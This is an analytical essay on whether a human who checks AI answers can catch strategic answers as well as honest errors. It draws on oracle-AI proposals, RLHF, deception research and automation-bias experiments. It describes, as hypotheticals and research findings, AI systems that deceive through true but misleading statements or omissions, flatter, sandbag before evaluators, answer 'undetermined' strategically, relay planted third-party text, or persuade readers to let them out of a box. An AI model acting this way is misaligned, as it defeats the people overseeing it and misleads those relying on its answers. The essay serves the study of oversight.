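# Does a human check on AI answers guard against strategic answers, or only against honest errors?

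## Background: AI that only answers, and the person who decides

In human mediation, a person reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether it takes effect. An editor who checks a machine translation before printing it is a mediator, and so is a doctor who reads a program's diagnosis before treating the patient. The AI system, whatever its design, is the answerer. Most people who work this way do so because AI systems make mistakes, and a reader who knows the subject will catch some of them before they do harm.

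Writers on AI safety worry about a system far more capable than any person whose goals turn out to be wrong. Some of them have suggested that such a system should only answer questions, so that a person always stands between it and the rest of the world. That person would then have to catch answers chosen to serve the system's goals as well as honest errors, and someone who is excellent at catching errors could still be poor at catching strategic answers.

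### The oracle and its box

An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the term, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The paper's oracle is also confined to a box and can be reset. The box is whatever confines the oracle, such as a computer in a locked room with no network connection and a screen for the answers. If the confinement works, the oracle can affect the outside world only through its answers. Resetting returns the oracle to an earlier state, so that nothing it picked up from one questioner carries over to the next.

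They turned to oracles because the general problem looked hard. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and a system well beyond that level would have great power to steer the future by whatever goals it happened to have. Getting the goals right had proved harder than people expected. An oracle could avoid some of this difficulty. A free system with a flawed goal can pursue it directly, by moving money, operating machinery or copying itself to other computers, without anyone's agreement. An oracle with the same flawed goal can at worst give a bad answer, which sits on a screen until somebody acts on it. The reset should also help, since a scheme that needs several conversations would have to start again each time.

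They still concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Some of the danger comes from engineering. Physical containment can fail, and programming a system so that it only ever tries to answer questions has its own problems. The rest comes from the reader, whose psychological weaknesses an oracle might exploit, perhaps even to persuade the reader to let it out of the box.

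Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, took the worry further in a taxonomy of oracles that LessWrong summarises. He pointed out that an oracle with goals of its own still has an input channel for questions and an output channel for answers, and that a capable enough system could have a deep impact through those two alone. He concluded that such an oracle would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human goals. That removes most of the reason for building an oracle, since anyone who knew how to give a machine such goals could let it act freely. But the argument gives rather little attention to the person who receives the answers. How much harm the answers do depends on that person, and Muehlhauser's conclusion follows only if they filter out very little of what a capable system would try.

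### One answer, from question to effect

Suppose a hospital's emergency department has long queues every weekend. The manager asks an AI answerer whether she should close a twenty-bed surgical ward on Saturdays and Sundays and move its nurses to the emergency department. She receives two pages of prose in favour of the closure. According to the answer, patients occupy only seven of the beds on an average weekend, the extra nurses should cut waiting times by a third, and the ward can reopen at a day's notice.

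She now reads the answer, and any check on it happens at this stage. She can compare the figure of seven beds with the hospital's own records in a few minutes, but she can't test the estimate of a third without a study of her own, so she has to trust it or discount it. She may ring the head nurse or ask the answerer another question. She might then approve the closure, reject it, try it for a month, or move only half the nurses. The answer has no effect until she signs a new rota, and even then the effect depends on dozens of other people, some of whom may object.

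Suppose the recommendation is bad. The average of seven beds covers June to August, when the surgeons operate less, but in January patients fill eighteen. The manager asks in September and checks the figure against last month's records, which match it. Her check confirms that the number is accurate, but the advice is still wrong. She would find the flaw if she asked which months the average covers, but nothing on the two pages prompts her to ask.

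The other case is a developer whose company's server is running out of space. He asks an answerer for a program to delete log files (the server's records of its own activity) older than ninety days, and he gets thirty lines of code. He reads or skims them and decides whether to run the program. One line is faulty because it selects files by age alone, and a colleague once stored the only copies of last year's invoices in the same folder. If the developer runs the program, it will delete the invoices within seconds.

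He is worse off than the manager in one respect, because his decision is the last human act before the effect, whereas a head nurse might notice something odd after the manager decides. But he can copy the folder, run the program on the copy and see what disappears. The manager can't test the closure first, so she has to rely on two pages of text, her own knowledge and whatever she thinks to look up.

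### How today's assistants compare

A language-model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever its user types. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A person asks, the system answers, and very often the person decides what happens next. This is basically how an oracle in the 2012 sense would be used, though the companies did not build these products as oracles.

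People mostly seem to keep that last step for themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled from Claude.ai between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, and the AI did the work with little or no human input in 18%. The researchers also graded each task by how serious an error would be. Of the conversations they could grade, 12% were high-stakes, meaning that an error would be irreversible or have major financial, legal or public consequences. Users took the output without changing it in 21% of the most trivial conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones. At every level, they most often reworked it for their own purposes.

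These numbers are good evidence that people rework the answers they get, but much weaker evidence that they check them. A manager who rewrites a memo in her own style but copies its average of seven beds without checking it counts as reworking the answer. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a model assigned them. The researchers tuned its instructions for each label on ten sample conversations until it agreed with them on all ten. The sample also leaves out Claude's agentic products, where one would expect people to do less.

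One way the assistants depart from the 2012 picture is that conversations run over many turns. Shao and colleagues found that trivial conversations averaged 6.5 turns and high-stakes ones 12.4. Users in the high-stakes group were also the most likely to respond mainly by asking for explanation or further detail, at 21%. These follow-up questions are sensible and should catch errors if the answerer is honest. But they also mean that when a decision matters most, much of what the mediator knows about the answer may have come from the system that wrote it.

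Scale is another difference from the locked room, which suggests a small team of careful questioners. Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users on November 2, 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Its mediators therefore include people who are tired, in a hurry or new to the subject. The same few models serve all of them, so a way of writing that gets past one kind of reader has a very large number of chances to do so.

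The largest departure is that many of these systems now act. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conversational tools, which respond to questions and instructions, from agentic tools, which take on tasks of many steps and run commands, use other programs and change files on their own. The boundary is blurry, since 21.9% of the turns in ChatGPT, the conversational product in the comparison, used at least one outside tool in the week before June 11, 2026. Fewer than 1% of active individual users used Codex, OpenAI's agentic product, over four weeks, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts. These figures understate the change because people who use Codex use it heavily. It produced 16.5% of the text that individual users got from the two products, and 63.3% on business accounts.

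OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is still the largest category of ChatGPT use outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have the system produce something or carry out a task. So the hospital manager's kind of question remains common, and the developer's kind is changing.

His thirty lines are a slightly old-fashioned case. A coding agent can both write a program and run it, and may do so dozens of times in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask its user by default to approve such actions. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans began using an automated check instead, which reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. An update of October 22 extended this default to most Claude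 apps. Users no longer approve each action unless they switch approval back on or the check refers a case to them. People often still review the work later. At Adobe, one of the companies Anthropic describes, engineers receive the finished code changes for review.

That may be close to what people want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 people in the United States, whose written answers leaned towards letting an AI do substantial parts of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. The sample is small, and people can easily say they want the final decision without exercising it. Still, if a person approves the result instead of every step, each decision covers more work, and a mediator who errs lets more through at once.

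### Training on approval

Human judgement also shapes these systems during training, before any mediator reads an answer. Approval training means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that in RLHF people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the preferred sort of answer more probable and the other sort less probable, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

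The manager's two-page memo may therefore read as it does partly because earlier readers liked memos of that kind. This is not necessarily a bad sign, since people often like an answer because it is right. But the mediator is supposed to withhold approval from bad answers, and the answerer's training has pushed it towards winning human approval.

In September, the manager has last month's records in front of her and has confirmed the figure of seven beds. The answerer may have used the summer average because it had only summer data, or because this was the accurate figure most likely to get her signature. The page would be identical in either case, and she would read it with the same care. If a flaw is accidental, her reading habits had no influence on where it fell. Does her check still work when the answerer chose the answer with her in mind?

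## Honest errors, strategic answers and the cases between them

Whether the answerer chose its answer with the manager in mind is really two questions, which people tend to confuse. The first is whether anyone chose the answer for what it would make her believe or do. The second is whether the flaw is where it is because readers like her tend not to look there.

For an honest error, the answer to both questions is no. The summer average is an honest error if the answerer had only summer data. Even if the manager always asked which months an average covers, the answerer would make the same mistake, and she would catch it.

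A strategic answer is one that a person or system chose for its effect on the reader. Suppose the answerer had figures for all twelve months, predicted that the January figure would put the manager off, and reported the summer average because she was unlikely to ask which months it covered. Her habits would then have influenced the mistake. A manager known for asking about months would have received a different memo, perhaps with sound averages and a doubtful promise about how quickly the ward could reopen.

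A flaw can fit a reader's blind spot by coincidence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they reproduce common misconceptions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives errors copied from Wikipedia as an example of falsehood without deceit. A reader who grew up with the same misconception will miss it, but it is still an honest error, because the model made it after learning from the same sources she did, not because she would miss it.

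### Where aim and fit come apart

An answer can be aimed at an outcome without being fitted to what the person checking it will miss. An answerer trying to bring about the closure might claim that the ward is empty every weekend, but the manager walks past it on Saturdays and would know that this is false. The answer is strategic, yet her check catches it easily. Strategic answers are dangerous mainly when whoever chooses them can predict what the mediator will miss.

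An error can also fit a reader's blind spots without anyone having aimed it at them. Suppose that during approval training people rate thousands of staffing memos. They mark down memos whose totals don't add up, because totals are easy to check, but they hardly ever notice an average over the wrong months. Training then removes the bad totals and leaves the bad averages. The manager gets a memo with correct arithmetic and a summer average. Nobody tried to mislead her, but the flaw survived because readers don't look for it. This is an approval-shaped error, a wrong answer that nobody aimed at the mediator but that persists because people tended to approve answers like it.

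Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe something very close to this, which they call "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). They argue that a model trained for human approval can get better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although no developer wanted this and no instruction asked for it. Their experiments are weak evidence that this happens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code, which made the training setup unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, it no longer supported the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they add that they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The critique therefore doesn't refute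 the idea of an approval-shaped error, but these experiments can't settle how common such errors are.

Approval-shaped errors and strategic answers both put flaws where people don't look, but they differ in whose habits the flaw follows. An approval-shaped error follows the habits of the people who rated earlier answers, and it can't move until somebody trains the model again. If the manager starts asking about months, she is protected against it at once. A strategic answerer can follow the manager's own habits, so if it notices that she now asks about months, it can move the flaw the same afternoon.

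### Evidence of aim

The wording of an answer is not enough to establish that it was strategic. Shkolnikov imagines a system that writes one sentence on whether it will trade on insider information and another on whether it will admit this to the user, choosing each by coin toss. A quarter of the time, the output is that it will make the trade and not tell the user. This looks like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the system selected the silence for its effect on the user.

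Shkolnikov proposes checking when a system favours a falsehood. A trading system that has made an illegal trade protects its gains by denying it, whereas one that has not gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a system favours the false report in both cases, it is merely unreliable. If it does so only where the falsehood benefits it, that is evidence that the benefit is part of the reason. Shkolnikov applies the comparison to the scores a model gives its possible next words, because a model often picks words partly at random and can print a false one while favouring the true one. In experiments on two families of open-weight models (ones whose internals anyone can inspect), some output looked deceptive even though such a benefit was not part of the reason for it. Other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a misleading reply.

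Researchers can therefore investigate a model's aim if they have many runs of the model and access to its scores, but a mediator has only one answer and no such access. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells somebody a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for three different reasons. It may lack good information and have completed the sentence plausibly. It may have mixed evidence but go along with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

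Shi and colleagues classify both the ignorant model and the agreeable model as cases of "behavioral" deception, in which the misleading output is a side effect of training. They call deception strategic only where there is evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the output for that reason. Grouping the two models together suits their purpose, which is partly to decide how developers should repair a model. For a mediator the two are better kept apart, because the ignorant model's mistakes can fall anywhere, while the agreeable model's fall where the user already holds a belief and is least likely to check.

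Other writers give aim little weight. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its results: a signal reliably gives the receiver a belief that differs from the signaller's own, the receiver acts rationally on that belief, and the signaller gains or stands to gain. No one has to infer an intention, and even a hallucination, a confident invention by a model, counts if it meets these conditions. An approval-shaped error might count too, provided the model in some sense represents the right answer. The definition is attractive because it relies on things an outsider can observe. But to know whether changing her habits will help, a mediator needs to know whether the flaw can adapt to the change, and she can't learn that from the results so far.

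### Competence and goodwill

People who rely on other people face a similar problem. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation from others. On their account, a reliable informant has to be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Doubting an informant's competence means suspecting honest errors, while doubting their benevolence means suspecting strategic answers. One of their examples is Joan, who can generally be trusted on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, even though she knows just as much about them then.

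They regard goodwill as the larger problem. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, so relying on their competence is usually a good bet, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. The point about competence doesn't carry over well to machines. A manager can assume that a colleague makes roughly the mistakes she would make, but she can't assume this of a language model, so she has to judge its competence from scratch as well as its goodwill.

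Sperber and colleagues note that an informant can lack benevolence through indifference as well as malevolence. Someone who has learned what people like to hear, and repeats it without caring whether it is true, isn't trying to harm anyone. Such a person is probably the closest human parallel to an AI whose errors come from being trained on human approval.

People can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. The manager examines the content when she compares the seven beds with her records, and the source when she asks who built the answerer and what they trained it to do. Some content, such as a valid logical proof, can be accepted without trusting its source. Most advice does require trust, and the signs people use to try to judge a speaker's honesty are poor. Sperber and colleagues review research in which even trained observers did badly at spotting lies from behaviour,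 including lies told by three-year-olds.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), used this research on detecting deception to challenge the argument that vigilance keeps communication reliable. Sperber replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) that hearers' vigilance is largely what makes speakers honest. If Sperber is right, part of everyday honesty exists because people who might otherwise lie expect to be caught. It would then be a mistake to trust an AI as much as we ordinarily trust people unless its training put it under some comparable pressure.

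### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the security engineers Anderson and Needham draw this distinction for machines. They contrast the ordinary task of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, with programming a computer that an opponent controls. They write about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. An opponent who controls the network can alter these messages at will, so the answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

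One of their cases concerns a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work at night while its central computers were busy. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine compared it with the number the customer typed. This guarded against accidents, since a customer who forgot his PIN or picked up his wife's card got no money. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money.

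The manager's check has the same gap. She confirms that the figure of seven beds is genuine, as the cash machine did with the PIN, but not that the figure applies to the decision she is making. With a careless answerer, this gap does harm only now and then, but an opponent would look for it and use it every time.

Such gaps are hard to find in advance, even for experts and even in a protocol of only a handful of messages. Anderson and Needham describe one serious flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years and another, in a protocol Needham had helped design, that went unnoticed for seventeen. Their main advice is that each message should explicitly include whom it concerns, what it is for and how recent it is, so that nobody can reuse a genuine piece of it in the wrong place. A rule that every average in a memo must include its dates would have protected the manager. The analogy is limited,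 though, because their opponent tampers with messages between parties who are mostly honest, while a mediator's opponent may be the one writing the message.

### Why a strategic answer may be true

According to Sperber and colleagues, a speaker who wants to produce an effect should choose whatever information is most likely to produce it, true or false. They add that when both would work equally well, the truth may be preferable because it is easier to manage. So a strategic answerer might tell the truth nearly all the time, and might even give good advice. If the ward really should close, and the answerer recommends closing it but would have done so whatever the records showed, the memo is both strategic and correct. The manager comes to no harm this time, but she learns nothing from a recommendation that didn't depend on the records.

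The same point explains how a misleading answer can get past a fact-checker who checks whether each sentence is true. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication, which states something false, from omission, which leaves out something relevant, and from pragmatic distortion, which misleads by framing or emphasis while every statement stays technically true. This check can catch only fabrication. The manager's summer average would pass it, as it passed her own check.

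Researchers' tests for deception in language models also focus on fabrication. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 of these benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabrication, while 18% tested for omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, but none made it the main subject. Omission is tested less partly because someone must decide beforehand what the answer should contain. Shi and colleagues suspect that a strategically deceptive system would prefer true but misleading statements because they are hardest to detect and penalise. This is reasoning rather than measurement, but such a system seems to have little reason to tell a lie that a reader can look up when a true statement would do.

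### Some hard cases

A model asked for sources may cite an article that does not exist, with plausible authors and a plausible journal. Shi and colleagues report that published estimates of how often this happens run from 6% to over 90%. The invention usually isn't meant to mislead anyone, and the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) would not count it as deception, since they exclude ordinary factual errors without evidence of deliberate misleading. It also looks like an honest error because a reader who looks the article up discovers the problem in a minute. But several lawyers have filed invented cases in court without looking them up, and if the habit survived training because raters didn't check citations either, the invention is approval-shaped.

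Flattery is the standard example of an error shaped by human approval. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists signs of it, including flattering but inaccurate assessments and abandoning a correct statement when the user objects. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats it as a predictable result of RLHF, since the people who rate answers often prefer agreeable and confident ones to correct ones. A model whose representation of human preferences doesn't distinguish honesty from agreement will then learn to agree. Shi and colleagues think most current flattery is of this kind, with no strategic aim. A model that agreed because it predicted a good rating would be strategic, but its replies would look the same.

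The manager's memo is true but leaves out the decisive fact. It is strategic only if the answerer had the January records and withheld them to get her signature. The definition of honesty in *Position* (2026) is broad enough to cover such withholding, because it rules out output that is "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval.

Sandbagging means deliberately giving weak answers, typically so that evaluators will underrate what a system can do. It is strategic, but a mediator who spots the weak answer and rejects it helps the strategy succeed. A check limited to accepting or rejecting answers therefore gives no protection against it. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the survey covered deception aimed at evaluators.

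An honest model can also pass on words that a hostile third party planted. A supplier might publish a web page of invented test results, knowing that AI systems will read it, and the answerer might then summarise the page faithfully for a hospital choosing equipment. Shkolnikov compares a model that reproduces a deceptive pattern from its context to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. This difference matters for judging the model but much less to the mediator, because somebody still chose the words for their effect on her. Anderson and Needham warn designers not to let an honest party be "used as an oracle by the opponent", meaning a party that performs some operation on whatever an opponent feeds it. A trusted assistant's summary makes the supplier's claims more credible than they would be on the supplier's own page.

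Finally, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raise the case of an oracle that answers "undetermined" whenever that serves its goals. This answer makes no claim about the world that a fact-checker could look up. The mediator could refute it only by answering the question herself, and she asked the oracle because she couldn't. A pattern over many questions might reveal the strategy, if "undetermined" came up more often where a straight answer would have worked against the oracle's goals.

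The table places each case by aim and fit.

| Case | Did anyone aim it at the reader? | Does the flaw fit what readers overlook? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Usually not | Only if raters' habits preserved it | Honest error, or approval-shaped error |
| Flattering answer | Usually not | Yes, people seldom check agreement | Approval-shaped error, unless the model agrees in order to gain by it |
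| True answer without the decisive fact | Yes, if the answerer had the fact and held it back | Yes, if it was held back because she wouldn't ask | Strategic answer, or honest error if the answerer lacked the fact |
| Deliberately weak answer | Yes | It need not, since rejection serves the aim | Strategic answer |
| Planted text, honestly passed on | Yes, the third party did | Often | Strategic answer from an honest answerer |
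| "Undetermined" whenever it suits | Yes | Yes, the mediator can't check it | Strategic answer |

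## How well a person filters honest errors

Honest errors should be the easiest of these cases for a mediator to handle, and some arithmetic shows how much her check can help.

### The check as a filter

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong before anyone reads them. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that the mediator accepts an answer that is wrong, and let a be the share of right answers that she accepts. Of all the answers, a share pm are wrong and get past her, and a share (1 − p)a are right and get past her. The wrong share among the answers she accepts is therefore

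pm / (pm + (1 − p)a)

Suppose the hospital manager reads 1,000 answers over the years, with p = 0.10, m = 0.20 and a = 0.95. She accepts 20 of the 100 wrong answers. She also accepts 855 of the 900 right answers and rejects the other 45, perhaps because they surprised her. Of the 875 answers she accepts, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%. Her check cuts the error rate from 10% to about 2.3%, but she loses 45 pieces of good advice and the time she spends reading.

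The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9, and the check multiplies those odds by m/a, here about 0.21. So how well she filters errors depends only on how much more readily she accepts right answers than wrong ones. A manager who accepts 95% of both leaves the odds unchanged, as does a stricter one who rejects half of both.

Using a single figure for m assumes that the person checking has enough time to look and enough skill to recognise a wrong answer. It also assumes that the errors fall without regard to her weak points, and that her mistakes are independent of the system's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this last point about hospitals that want a language model as a second reader: a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the doctor.

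Suppose that 75 of the hundred wrong answers the manager checks contain slips that she almost always spots, and she accepts only 3 of them. The other 25 rest on a misconception she shares, and she accepts 17. Her overall miss rate is still 0.20. If the next version of the answerer no longer makes the slips, its error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, but the number of wrong answers she accepts falls only from 20 to 17. Her miss rate rises to 0.68, although she checks answers exactly as she did before.

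A reviewer may also miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so more accurate output can become harder to verify. One therefore can't apply a miss rate measured on a poor system to a good one.

Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on what a mistake would cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss from a wrong one, c the cost of checking, and r the probability that an answer is still wrong after checking. Accepting an answer unchecked costs (1 − q)L on average, and checking it costs c + rL, so checking is cheaper when q < 1 − r − c/L. Suppose a check takes £30 of the manager's time and leaves 2% of answers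 wrong. If a mistake would cost £3,000, she should check any answer she is less than 97% sure of. If it would cost £40, she should check only those she is less than 23% sure of. Like the filter formula, the rule needs adjusting for reviewers of uneven skill, correlated errors and errors that the reviewer introduces.

### How often the answers are wrong

The value of p varies with the kind of statement. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied the full record of a 21,000-line software tool that Claude wrote over several weeks in response to 678 instructions. Leith split Claude's replies into statements, and language models from two rival companies checked about 3,900 of them against the code and the project's history. One model rated 94.3% of plain factual statements as accurate, along with 91.1% of explanations of how existing code worked and 89.3% of diagnoses of what had gone wrong.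 The other model's scores were similar, and a person who reviewed 400 of the verdicts mostly agreed with them.

Proposed fixes had the lowest accuracy, at 79.4%. But that figure counts a proposal as a failure even if the user simply decided against it, perhaps because the benefit was too small. Without those cases, accuracy rises to 93.4%, about the same as for facts. Much of the apparent weakness of advice is therefore a difference of judgement between the adviser and the person who decides, which matters to a mediator but is not error.

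The error rate also depends on whether one counts single statements or whole replies. About 6% of the factual statements were wrong, but 23% of the replies contained at least one inaccuracy, even without counting the proposed fixes. A mediator who approves a whole memo faces a rate closer to 23%.

In one of Leith's examples of these errors, a user couldn't find a file that Claude had pointed to, and Claude explained that the file was in its own workspace, which the user couldn't access. The explanation was specific and plausible but wrong. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed.

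This is a single project, and the numbers differ in other fields. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, consulted medical texts and answered 93.0% of multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly. On open-ended questions drawn from recent case reports, it answered 80.5% correctly, and the weakest model tested answered 60.2%. Both tests included only questions for which the system had found enough evidence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses, many of them mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Ten percent is a reasonable round figure for p, but it may be far too low for hard, open-ended questions.

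### Automation bias

Measuring m requires answers known to be wrong, so researchers usually plant errors in the advice they give people and see who follows it. They mostly find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The term comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

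The review's clearest estimate of how well people filter honest errors comes from an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

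Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

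The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. The second gap understates the effect of a bad recommendation, because the flawed-advice group received errors in only half of its cases. If that group did as well as the other on its three cases without errors, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with them. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

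*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people working alone with people who could consult a chatbot. Participants solved reasoning puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer, and hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time.

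When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if 10% of a system's answers were wrong, 8.7% of the answers people followed would be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half its answers were wrong.

These puzzles are a hard test because the chatbot's wrong answers were, by design, the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so a person's errors were not independent of the chatbot's. The same thing happens in ordinary use whenever the model's answer reflects a misconception the reader also has. The result is therefore relevant to honest errors, though it probably overstates how often people miss errors of other kinds.

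In the main experiment by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited and could change their minds. None of the AI's errors were planted. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. Still, a source on the right topic seems to have reassured physicians who were about to catch the error.

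AI advice also makes people less willing to leave a question open. The five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave participants advice that was usually wrong, and access to it nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. The filter formula omits this effect because it allows only acceptance and rejection. A manager who would have put off the ward closure for lack of evidence may approve it after reading a fluent memo.

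In other experiments, people have filtered errors better. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices learning to diagnose cancer departed from an AI's classification 75.6% of the time when it was wrong and 13.8% of the time when it was right, which gives m = 0.244 and a = 0.862, close to the manager's figures. But in a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements.

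| Who checked | Wrong answers accepted (m) | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong share left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager in the worked example | 20% | 95% | 2.3% |
| Novices in *Tool and Trainer?* | 24.4% | 86.2% | 3.0% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 79.8% | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | 57.7% | 92.2% | 6.5% |
| Shaw and Nave, 30 seconds a puzzle | 72.3% | 67.4% | 10.6% |

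The last row comes from a second experiment, with a time limit on each puzzle. People under the limit followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so their check did not help filter out errors. By contrast, a time limit did not change how often wrong advice overturned pathologists' correct judgements in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not a miss rate.

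In the planted-error studies, the experimenters chose the errors in advance and gave the same ones to everybody in a group, without tailoring them to what a particular radiologist overlooks. The results are therefore evidence about honest errors, and much weaker evidence about a persuader told to mislead. The planted errors were also far more frequent than most real ones, so readers had more reason to be on guard than they would in ordinary work.

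### When the mediator is the weaker judge

Rejecting an answer helps only if the mediator can replace it with a better one. In the worked example, the manager rejected 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones. To have as many right answers as she would have had by accepting everything, she must answer at least 45 of those 125 questions, or 36%, correctly herself. That seems well within reach for someone who knows her hospital.

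At the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people checking a system that is wrong 10% of the time would reject about 20 wrong answers and 66 right ones in every thousand. They would need to solve 77% of those 86 puzzles to break even, but people working alone solved fewer than half, so their check would make the final answers worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The loss occurred when the AI was better than the person, while the combination beat both when the person was better.

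One study reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues tested people and an AI on two tasks with the same interface. The AI classified 73% of bird images correctly, people managed 81%, and together they reached 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again got 73%, but people got 55%, and together they got 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the machine.

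Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between them. Individual trials in medicine have found a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians using it were not clearly better than the AI alone.

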